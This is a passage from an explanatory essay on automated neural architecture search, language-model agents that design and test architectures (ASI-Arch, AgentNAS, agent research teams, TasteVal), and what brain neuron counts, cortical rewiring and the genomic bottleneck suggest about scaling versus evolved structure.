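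1. It trains each replacement layer separately to reproduce the output of the original layer. This takes only about a thousand short training runs, because the same replacements can appear in many combinations.
2. It puts each replacement into the original model by itself and measures how much the model's answers change. An optimization program then chooses the combination with the lowest total damage that meets given limits on speed and memory.
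3. It trains the assembled model as a whole to imitate the original.

Adding up the damage assumes that the replacements don't interact much, which is only roughly true. The last stage repairs some of the resulting errors. NVIDIA released a model made with Puzzle that has 51 billion weights, produces text 2.17 times as fast as the original, and keeps 98.4 percent of its accuracy. The search and repair used about 45 billion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion for training the original.

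NVIDIA has since applied the method to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models* (2026). The goal was to make the model run 1.6 times as fast on long texts and 1.2 times as fast on short ones. For long texts, the main saving came from replacing 8 of the 18 layers that attended to the whole text with sliding-window layers, which cut the memory for earlier tokens by 40 percent. For short texts, it came mainly from removing a quarter of the experts.

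There are 43,758 ways to choose 8 layers out of 18, and the number of experts can differ from layer to layer. People have little basis for guessing the best combination, but a program can score many of them with little compute. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) uses the same approach to compress language models that combine a mixture of experts with different kinds of sequence layer.

Another NVIDIA team, led by Yuxian Gu, developed a related method called PostNAS in *Jet-Nemotron* (2025). It starts with a trained transformer and freezes the feedforward layers, so only the attention layers need retraining. A search first finds which attention layers matter most. The researchers then compare several kinds of linear attention to replace the others, design an improved version, and search for the sizes that run best on the available chips.

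Jet-Nemotron's 2-billion-weight model keeps full attention in only two layers. It matched or beat open models of similar size, including Qwen3, on a range of tests, and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast. That figure is for very long inputs, where a standard transformer spends most of its time reading its memory of earlier tokens. It processed the initial input up to 6.1 times as fast. These gains come from both automated search and a new layer that people designed, so they don't measure the value of search alone.

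The compute needed for such searches is still falling. *DASH* (2026) applies differentiable search, the idea behind DARTS, to models that mix types of attention, and the search takes only minutes on one GPU. That doesn't include training the original model, which makes these fast searches possible.

### Where search has paid

Search has done best when developers had a clear limit on computation. For phone-sized ImageNet networks, Liu and colleagues list errors of 29.4 percent for MobileNet and 26.3 percent for ShuffleNet, both designed by people. AmoebaNet-C, which Real and colleagues found by search, had an error of 24.3 percent with about as much arithmetic as MobileNet. LFM2, Puzzle and PostNAS brought similar efficiency gains to language models.

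Search helped less when developers could use a larger network. The hand-designed networks in the CIFAR-10 comparisons were about as accurate as the searched ones, and later tests indicated that much of the searched networks' accuracy came from the training recipe and the human design of the search space. AmoebaNet's ImageNet record also depended on enlarging the network.

The networks these searches found were usually smaller, faster or slightly more accurate at tasks that other networks could already do, and none had a clearly new capability. Jet-Nemotron may allow a given chip to process some very long inputs, but a transformer could process them with more memory and time. Even Primer, which had the largest measured reduction in training compute, only matched the loss of a standard transformer. These results are good evidence that search can improve efficiency, but they don't support the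 claim that general intelligence requires a searched architecture.

These results are weaker evidence that search could never find a new capability, because the programs were hardly designed to find one. They scored candidates by accuracy or loss on familiar tests after short training runs, so a design that learned something new only after much longer training would probably have lost to an ordinary one. The candidates also consisted mostly of parts that people had already invented. Primer's search program had more freedom because it could change individual instructions, but it still started from a transformer and ended with something very close to one.

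A larger search space might change this, but it would also contain many more bad candidates. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) observe in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* that even efficient search methods depend on spaces that experts design by hand for each task, whereas language models can write new architectures directly as code.

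## Architecture research done by language-model agents

A language model that writes code can propose any layer it can program, so the search no longer needs a preset list of operations. Since 2025, several teams have had language models run the whole research loop, in which the model writes an architecture, has it trained, reads the results and decides what to try next. Researchers call a language model that uses tools over many steps like this an agent.

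People still limit the search by choosing the network the agent starts from, the parts it may change, the size of each candidate and the way to score it. The model may also favor ideas already found in human papers and code.

### ASI-Arch

The best-known of these systems is ASI-Arch, which a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions announced in July 2025. Their paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, reported 106 new state-of-the-art designs. The current version, retitled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports 105.

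All the designs are forms of linear attention. The search started from DeltaNet, a human-designed layer that preceded the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks one of its ten best designs as a parent and four other good designs for reference. It gives a language model summaries of these, along with relevant notes from a library that the team distilled from about 100 papers. The model then explains its new idea and writes the code for it.
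2. Other models reject ideas that are too similar to earlier ones and look for mistakes in the code. One such mistake is letting a position see later tokens, which would make predicting the next one trivial.
3. The system trains a network with 20 million weights on 1 billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging agent reads the error message and repairs it. A monitor stops any run that is very slow or has a suspiciously low loss.
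4. Another model compares the result with those of the parent and other close relatives, and records what the change seems to have done. Later rounds can use this analysis.

The system ranks designs by

F = ⅓[σ(Δloss) + σ(Δtests) + J]

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in loss and test scores. The function σ limits the range of each, so that a huge gain in one can't outweigh everything else. J, which makes up a third of the score, is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance.

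| Stage | Weights | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,350 of 1,773 designs beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion | 105 of about 150 designs counted as state of the art |
| Final check | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | Five designs tested |

In the final check, DeltaNet averaged 51.04 percent on 14 tests, and Mamba2, a strong human-designed rival, averaged 51.38. The best of the five new designs averaged 52.01, which put it 0.97 points ahead of DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's lead. The weakest was only 0.07 points ahead of DeltaNet.

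### How much the margins mean

These networks are small. Each final run used about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/2,700 of the compute used to train GPT-3. Most of the 105 designs got no further than the first check, which trained each network on only about three tokens per weight. An advantage measured in small networks this early in training may shrink or grow in larger ones.

The margins are also small compared with the noise. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet in the final check. Most of that gap came from one test of yes-or-no questions, on which it scored 6.6 points lower. One erratic test can therefore move the average by about half of the best new design's lead.

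Another problem is that the search selected designs partly by their scores on tests that the paper then reports. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on those tests, but by only 0.29 on six tests that the search had not used. Xu and colleagues take the smaller gain as evidence that the improvement is real, and it does suggest that some of the improvement carried over. It is well under half the gain on the original tests, though some of the new tests may be harder to improve on.

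The new designs also trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and needed more memory. All the networks in the comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so DeltaNet could have trained on at least a fifth more text in the time the new designs took.

The number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments, which the team presents as evidence that more compute reliably leads to more discoveries. But a constant success rate against a fixed baseline would produce the same line. The 105 designs are also variations on one layer that all meet the same threshold, so they don't amount to 105 successive advances.

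The team later generalized the system in *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026). The paper's architecture results have the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and 0.97-point gain, so they appear to come from the original run rather than a replication. In new experiments on other parts of AI development, agents that wrote rules for cleaning training data raised average test scores by 3.96 points, and agents that redesigned a reinforcement learning method raised scores on one mathematics contest by up to 12.5 points. The baselines differ too much for a strict comparison, but this kind of agent found its largest gains outside architecture.

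### Agents against other kinds of search

ASI-Arch's main results compare its designs with human ones, so they don't show how much the agents' reasoning contributed. The team also ran a smaller comparison, without a random baseline, against OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program that also evolves code with a language model. Given the same model and 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch produced a usable design 37 percent of the time and OpenEvolve 8 percent.

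Jeong and colleagues included random search in tests of their system, AgentNAS. A language model first designs a network for a task. It then turns the network into a template with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each slot. An ordinary search program looks for the best of up to 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations of these alternatives.

AgentNAS beat all the published baselines on 11 of 17 small tasks, which ranged from sorting images to predicting the results of chess games. Within the language model's template, random search did about as well as evolution, much as in earlier architecture searches, and each won on three of six tasks. The choice of search space mattered far more than the choice of search method. On CIFARTile, a puzzle made from four small photographs, random search reached an error rate of 11.3 percent with 160 candidates from the template, compared with 69.1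 percent with 1,000 candidates from an earlier, much broader space.

Jeong and colleagues also separated the effect of the architecture from that of the training settings. The language model's first network for CIFARTile had an error rate of 69.6 percent. Tuning only its training settings for 160 rounds reduced this to 57.2 percent, while allowing the architecture to change as well reduced it to 11.2 percent in the same number of rounds. Allowing architecture changes helped more than tuning alone on five of the six tasks. This is good evidence that architecture matters on small, unusual problems, but the tests didn't include large language models.

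Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, compared language-model agents with Composer, Meta's architecture search program, which doesn't use agents. Eleven agents had 24 hours to arrange known building blocks into architectures, testing candidates with millions of weights. Their 14 designs, enlarged to 1 billion weights, consistently beat both Llama 3.2 and Composer's designs. The best design that combined attention with Mamba layers improved accuracy by 3.8 percent over Llama 3.2. However, Composer's designs have been tested at larger sizes, and Acun et al. (2026), in *Composer*, report lower loss than the baselines at up to 8 billion weights.

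The agents beat human designs when they arranged existing parts. In a separate experiment, agents had to write new attention mechanisms, and the results fell slightly short of the best human designs, coming within 2.3 and 2.6 percent of them on two tests with long inputs.

### Keeping only what helps

In 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a much simpler loop. An agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it for a fixed time, and keeps the change only if the model gets better at predicting unseen text. The fixed time and single score make it easy to use as a formal benchmark. Pepe and colleagues report that an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte, lower (better) than the best published result. But an agent can improve this score by changing the optimizer or other training settings, so the benchmark doesn't isolate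 architecture.

A search that keeps only immediate improvements can also get stuck, as Lehman and Stanley argued about objectives in general. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) reports a case of this. Over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours, one agent tested roughly 100 changes to an unusual vision transformer whose attention compares channels of information instead of positions in the image.

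Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7 to 96.6 percent. About 80 percent of that gain came from the first change, which added a feedforward layer to each attention block, as in a standard transformer. After 13 experiments the agent reached a plateau, and only 6 of the next 29 changes helped. On ImageNet, 18 changes raised accuracy by a total of 0.26 points.

The agent sometimes identified the problem without acting on it. Late in the project it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family," then proposed another small adjustment to the same design. It also carried settings from the small task to a larger one, where they hurt performance, until people told it to retune them. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of this caution to the keep-or-discard rule they had imposed. They ran the project once and had no human researcher working on the same problem, so they could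 not tell whether a person would have done better.

### A team of sixteen agents

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such plateaus by giving each agent a background in a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. All 16 agents ran on GPT-6 Astra. Each kept private notes but could read everyone's results. In each of the team's 80 turns, one agent proposed a change to Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a recent human-designed layer.

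After every researcher had taken one turn, a formula decided who went next:

A = r + c√(log n / N)

Here r is a researcher's average recent success, N is the researcher's number of recent turns, n is the whole team's number of recent turns, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is a bonus for researchers who have had few recent turns. A researcher with two recent turns gets twice the bonus of one with eight.

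The 80 turns produced 63 trained networks of 150 million weights each. This comparison gave every architecture the same total compute, unlike ASI-Arch's, so slower designs trained on less text. The team then enlarged the best design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), to 1.3 billion weights and trained it on nearly six times as much text as ASI-Arch used for its finalists.

| Test | GDN2, 150 million | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
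|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Finding facts planted in long texts | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| Answering from real documents | Not tested | Not tested | 32.5% | 33.4% |

At the larger size, CFDN also led two other human designs in every category. Its advantage over GDN2 at finding planted facts shrank from four points to less than half a point, while its result on common-sense questions went from slightly worse than GDN2's to clearly better. The scores that guided the search again overstated CFDN's improvement over GDN2, putting it at 21 points on a quicker retrieval test.

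Liu and colleagues also repeated the search with parts of the organization removed. They scored designs in units scaled to the normal variation in each test, with GDN2 at zero. The best design scored 1.04 with the full team, 0.54 without the different backgrounds, 0.56 with the private notes erased, and 0.76 when all agents got equal turns. Each version of the search was run only once, so a lucky find could account for some of the differences. The experiment did not compare the agents with random search or with human researchers.

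### How new the designs are

CFDN is a good example of how these agents innovate. GDN2 stores what it has read in a matrix, which it multiplies by a key, k, to recall a value. CFDN adds a vector that contributes the same amount whatever the key:

recalled value = m + Sk

The matrix S acts like the slope of a straight line and the vector m like its intercept. When the recalled value is wrong, CFDN corrects m first and then uses S to fix what is left. For example, if the answer should be 10 and the memory gives 6, correcting m might make up 1 of the missing 4, leaving S to work on the other 3.

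One agent proposed the vector, drawing on a published design that already included an intercept. Two others refined how the memory used it. A later version corrected S first, which improved text prediction but harmed retrieval, so a fourth agent reversed the order. Several agents reasoned their way to a real change in how the layer works, but the result is a modification of a known kind of memory.

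The other systems show the same pattern. The ASI-Arch team had a language model trace where each design idea came from, and it attributed 52 percent to published papers, 38 percent to the system's own experiments and 10 percent to original thinking. Among the 105 best designs, it attributed only 7 percent of the ideas to original thinking. Those designs mostly relied on gates and convolutions. The top scorer sends information along several paths and gives each its own gate, so short-range and long-range paths can both be fully open instead of sharing a fixed total.

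*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) instructs its agents to include a new structural principle in every design and forbids minor variations on known models. These instructions don't show whether the agents complied, and it is hard to distinguish a new principle from a variation. Attention, for example, was used in earlier models before the transformer relied on it almost entirely.

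It is also unclear whether any large model uses a design that agents found, because leading companies could have adopted one without saying so. Weak evidence suggests that the ASI-Arch designs did not become standard. More than a year later, Liu and colleagues chose three strong linear-attention layers to beat, and all three were designed by people.

### How well models choose experiments

Most of these studies can't separate good ideas from good programming or a large budget. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to measure only the choice of experiments. A model or a human expert described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carried out all of them. Each attempt got 40 hours on one H100 chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The baseline for each of the eight tasks was the best human attempt.

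Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, meaning it typically reached a comparable score with less than half the experimental compute. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, ignoring the compute used, doubled only about every 15 months.

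Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark provides the best direct comparison with human researchers, but it may provide little evidence about architecture research. They keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them. Of the subjects they name, "pre-training language models" is the closest to architecture research and could involve it. The others include choosing data and modeling human preferences. They published one example task, which they left out of the benchmark. In that task, the architecture is fixed and the goal is to improve the training data.

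They also had a model classify 540 final submissions by how new they were. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent followed known recipes, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent modified a known part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to develop a new principle, so this result doesn't show that people are more inventive than models.

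The models were clearly weak at judging evidence. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This is a serious fault in architecture research, where many real gains are about as small as the noise.

### When a scaled network does the searching

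If the best architecture searcher is itself a large network, money spent on scaling also improves architecture search, so the two are no longer rival uses of a budget. A company could train the largest model its current design allows, use it to find a better design, and train the next model with that design. Clune expected hand design and automated search to contribute to each other, and this cycle would be an extreme case of that.

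There is some evidence that more capable models are better at searching for architectures. In TasteVal, models' efficiency at choosing experiments has recently doubled with every 4.6-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. The results in AgentNAS are more mixed. Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion weights, designed better starting networks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two of six tasks. But it often failed at the harder task of writing a usable search space, and the search then made its designs worse on five of the six tasks.

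Small gains could also compound. If each of five generations of models found a design with a compute multiplier of 1.25, and every gain held at full size, the combined multiplier would be about 3. The agent doing the search can reduce the number of experiments needed, but a design whose advantage appears only in large networks must still be tested in large networks.

If a scaled transformer invented an architecture with a new kind of memory, and that successor reached general intelligence, people could still disagree about whether architecture search was necessary. A supporter of scaling could say that the 2017 transformer design was enough, since it needed no further ideas from people. A supporter of search could reply that the transformer succeeded only by finding its replacement. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to give the transformer all the compute used for the search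 and the successor, and see whether it reached the same abilities. A transformer that could invent such an architecture without help would already have much of the general capability that the new design was supposed to provide.

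## What brains show about evolved structure and size

Evolution is the only search process known to have produced human-level minds, so both sides of the dispute cite brains. Supporters of scaling say the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with more neurons. Their opponents say animals are born with elaborate wiring that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Good evidence supports both claims, which mostly concern different stages of evolution.

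### A scaled-up primate brain

Elephants and many whales have larger brains than people do, so brain size alone can't explain human abilities. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argues that the number of neurons explains them better. To count neurons, she turns brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counts the nuclei in small samples, and uses a stain to identify those from neurons.

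Her later chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) compares the results across species. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent brain weighing 1.5 kilograms, the weight of a human brain, would have about 12 billion neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, roughly what the primate rule predicts. The same rule predicts 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

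The figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four male brains and that the true average could be between 73 and 99 billion. Another team used the same method on five brains from elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Roberto Lent, who helped develop the method, has defended the original figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). Even the lower average is more than twice the estimate for chimpanzees, so the argument for scale doesn't depend on which average is right.

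Which neurons to count matters more. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that an elephant's brain had three times as many neurons as a human's. But 97.5 percent of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and helps control movement, and only 2 percent were in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern.

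| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

Researchers still dispute how many cortical neurons whales have. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used a different counting method and estimated that pilot whales have over 37 billion, more than people. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such figures come from sampling too little tissue, since the same method had given the minke whale 12.8 billion. For their own count, they measured half of one whale's brain and doubled the result. If the pilot whale figure is right, the number of cortical neurons is a much poorer guide to intelligence.

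If Herculano-Houzel is right, adding neurons helps most when they go into the cortex. That is partly a claim about structure, and so is the finding that primates fit more neurons into a brain of a given size than rodents do. Larger primate cortices are also wired differently from smaller ones. A cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many that send fibers through the white matter, which carries the long-distance connections.

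Human and mouse tissue also differ in more than size. *Of mice and men* (2025) reports that interneurons, which inhibit nearby cells, make up 30 percent of neurons in the human samples and 12 percent in the mouse samples. The human cells in the study also had more branches.

Even so, nobody has found a radically new mechanism in the human brain. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation that prolonged growth before birth may account for much of the brain's size. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay sympathetic to scaling, asks why human and ape brains are so alike if people owe their intelligence to a special architecture.

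In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) makes one of the main arguments for evolved structure, yet he accepts much of the case for scaling. He sees no evidence that the human brain uses a fundamentally different principle from the mouse's. He thinks evolving the mouse was the hard part, and that the step from mouse to human intelligence may be small. The neuron counts are therefore good evidence that scaling works once a suitable architecture exists, but they can't show whether the transformer is one.

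### One circuit for many senses

In the 1970s, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex performs the same basic operation. On this view, one area handles sight and another handles sound mainly because they receive different inputs. If so, evolution produced one good module and repeated it, much as engineers stack identical transformer blocks.

The number of neurons under a given area of cortex varies between species. An influential 1980 study reported about 147,000 under each square millimeter in various mammals, but Herculano-Houzel and colleagues give averages of about 80,000 for humans and 11,000 for the elephant. Larger brains therefore don't simply add identical columns of cells. They could still share a circuit, since the same wiring could be packed more or less densely.

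A more direct test is to give one part of the cortex another part's input. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur redirected nerve fibers from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound to the cortex. They found that the ferrets' auditory cortex developed groups of neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does.

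In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether ferrets could use visual signals rerouted to the auditory cortex. They trained the rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still recognized lights as visual after the researchers damaged the normal visual pathway, but lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

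*Against cortical reorganisation* points out that this task only required the ferrets to detect a light. They didn't have to tell one angle from another, so the experiment doesn't show that they could use the new angle-sensitive neurons to do so. It does show that auditory cortex can process visual signals well enough to guide behavior.

The result resembles the experiments in which dense networks learned local connections from images, because the input supplied some of the structure in both cases. But the ferrets' auditory cortex already had its layers, cell types and learning rules. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes a similar mixture in normal development. The cortex begins as a sheet with common features throughout. Genes then mark out regions, and neural activity helps form the finer modules within them.

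### What animals can do at birth

The cortex holds only about 19 percent of a human brain's neurons. The cerebellum holds most of the others, and all the remaining structures together hold less than 1 percent. Those structures include the brainstem, which keeps the body breathing, and the striatum, which helps animals learn from rewards, so a small part of the brain can be essential. Cell types also vary outside the cortex. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (2026) reports that even the mouse's white matter has 61 percent as much cell-type diversity as its cerebral cortex.

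Zador argues that evolution explains most animal behavior, rather than an unusually clever way of learning. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

Innate structure can also make learning easier. Rats have "place cells," each active when the rat is in a particular spot. These cells begin forming a map the first time a young rat explores outside the nest, but the map's content depends on where the rat goes. Zador thinks human infants similarly start with circuits for faces and perhaps for language, and then fill in the details. Like Dario Amodei, he therefore compares training an artificial network to evolution and learning combined.

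### The genomic bottleneck

Whatever an animal inherits has to fit in its genome, apart from what it gets from its mother's cells and surroundings. The genome of the tiny worm *C. elegans* has plenty of room to list the connections between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table marking which of them connect has 302² = 91,204 entries, at one bit each. Its genome has about 100 million letters, each of which takes two bits because there are four possible letters, so it can hold about 200 million bits.

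The human genome is far too small for such a list. Zador uses round figures of 10¹¹ neurons and 1,000 connections per neuron:

- **Connections to list:** 10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁴
- **Bits to name each target:** log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37
- **Bits for the full list:** 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵
- **Bits in the genome:** 2 × 3 × 10⁹ = 6 × 10⁹

The list of connections would need about 600,000 times as much space as the whole genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Genes must therefore encode rules for growing connections, such as "connect to cells with this chemical marker." Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck." He suggests the limit may be useful, because a short rule is more likely than a long list to work in new situations.

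The arithmetic gives some support to both sides. The genome is too small to specify every connection in a finished human brain, so growth and learning must supply most of the detail. But six billion bits is 750 megabytes, and a few kilobytes of code can define a transformer, so even a small part of the genome could contain a lot of innate structure.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested how much skill could pass through such a bottleneck. They gave every unit in a network a binary label, like a set of chemical markers. A much smaller "genomic" network took the labels of two units as input and produced the weight between them. HyperNEAT also generates a large network from a small one, but Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent instead of evolution.

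The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. The table shows how well the rebuilt networks did before any further training.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy when rebuilt | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
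| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A small set of rules can produce a network that already works. In a simple video game, a network rebuilt after about 3,500-fold compression played almost as well as a trained one.

The benefits for later learning were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt network started ahead but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy. Rules learned from digits slightly slowed learning about pictures of clothing. Rules for the first two layers of the photograph network helped it learn to read house numbers, and worked better than copying the original weights. A simulated running robot also adapted faster to stronger gravity when it started from compressed weights.

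These experiments show that innate ability can be encoded compactly. They are weaker evidence for architecture search, because people chose the layers and the method compressed only the weights. The tasks were also narrow, and the largest compression was far below the 600,000-fold gap in Zador's calculation.

### Networks built from a fly's wiring

Researchers can also study evolved structure by copying it. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, describes an artificial network that models 64 cell types in the fruit fly's visual system. The researchers took the network's pattern of connections from the fly's connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. They then used gradient descent to set the unknown properties of the cells and synapses so that the network could detect motion in videos.

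The trained networks correctly predicted the responses of many real cell types to light and movement, although the researchers hadn't trained them on recordings from those cells. So in this system, researchers can infer much of what each cell does from the wiring and the task together.

That doesn't show that the fly's wiring is better than the alternatives. To find out, researchers would have to shuffle the connections while keeping their number the same, then train the real and shuffled networks equally well. The fly's wiring might not do better, since many different random wirings did well in the image-recognition experiments. Even if it clearly did, the result would apply to only one specialized visual system.

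### Whether evolution's success means that search is necessary

Evolution shaped the brain's topology, but also how synapses change, what animals find rewarding and how long childhood lasts. Because topology explains only part of evolution's success, that success doesn't prove that engineers have to search for a topology.

Evolution also worked under limits that engineers don't face. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip performs billions of steps. Neurons also use a lot of energy, about 6 kilocalories a day per billion, by Herculano-Houzel's estimate. At that rate the human brain uses 516 kilocalories a day, about a quarter of the body's total. She suggests that our ancestors could support so many neurons only after they began cooking, which made food quicker to eat and richer in usable energy. Some of the brain's structure may be there to save energy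 or space, and a network running in a data center might not need it.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* estimated how much computation it might take to repeat evolution's search. She multiplied a rough figure for the computation in all animals' nervous systems, 10²⁵ FLOP per second, by the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons evolved. The result is 10⁴¹ FLOP, about 300 quadrillion times the compute used to train GPT-3. She put the computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood at about 10²⁴ FLOP, only three times GPT-3's training compute.

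Those estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. The lower one assumes that a suitable architecture and learning rule are already in place, while the higher one includes the computation needed to find them from almost nothing. Engineers could probably search with far less computation than evolution used, because they can use gradients, copy known designs and select directly for intelligence, but a blind search on evolution's scale would be impractical.

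Evolution's success is also weaker evidence than it seems about how hard intelligence is to find, because of an observation selection effect that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if intelligent life evolves on only one planet in a trillion trillion, anyone who asks the question will live on a planet where it did. We would therefore see that intelligence evolved here whether evolution produces it easily or almost never.

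Other lineages are better evidence than our own, because we could have existed without them. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, and their last common ancestors with us had much simpler brains. This suggests that evolution can reach fairly flexible intelligence by several routes. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that some birds behave almost as flexibly as chimpanzees despite having far smaller brains. Birds don't have a layered cortex like ours, so that structure seems unnecessary for this level of intelligence. None of these animals has reached human-level generality, though, so they are weak evidence about the step to that level.

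### One algorithm or many parts

These arguments reflect a disagreement about what general intelligence is. Some researchers think it comes from one compact algorithm that can learn almost anything. In that case, one good architecture might be enough, and improving it should help with every task. Others think general intelligence is a collection of narrower methods, each suited to a particular kind of problem. Designers or a search may then have to find many parts, and progress on one may do little for the others.

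Brain injuries provide evidence that the brain has specialized parts. Zador notes that losing a particular area of the cortex permanently removes much of a person's ability to process faces. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says it is surprisingly hard to find injuries that lower general intelligence rather than specific abilities. But the essay notes that people can recover remarkably well from losing half the brain early in life, which suggests that at least some of the specialization is learned rather than fixed in advance.

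The two views can be combined. A compact learning system could build many specialized skills, just as a transformer trained only to predict text learns both arithmetic and translation. The same brain can learn both chess and Go, but chess practice might do little for someone's Go because much of what a player learns is specific to chess. On this account, finding specialized parts in a trained network or an adult brain doesn't show that they had to be designed separately.

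Zador doubts that human intelligence is general. He describes it as a specialized set of abilities and argues that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it." In 2019 he listed language and reasoning among the areas where networks couldn't match a four-year-old. Language models have since become very good at both without copying the brain's layout, which counts against the broad form of his claim. His other examples, such as building a nest or stalking prey, depend on skills that evolution refined for much longer, and success with text is weak evidence about those.
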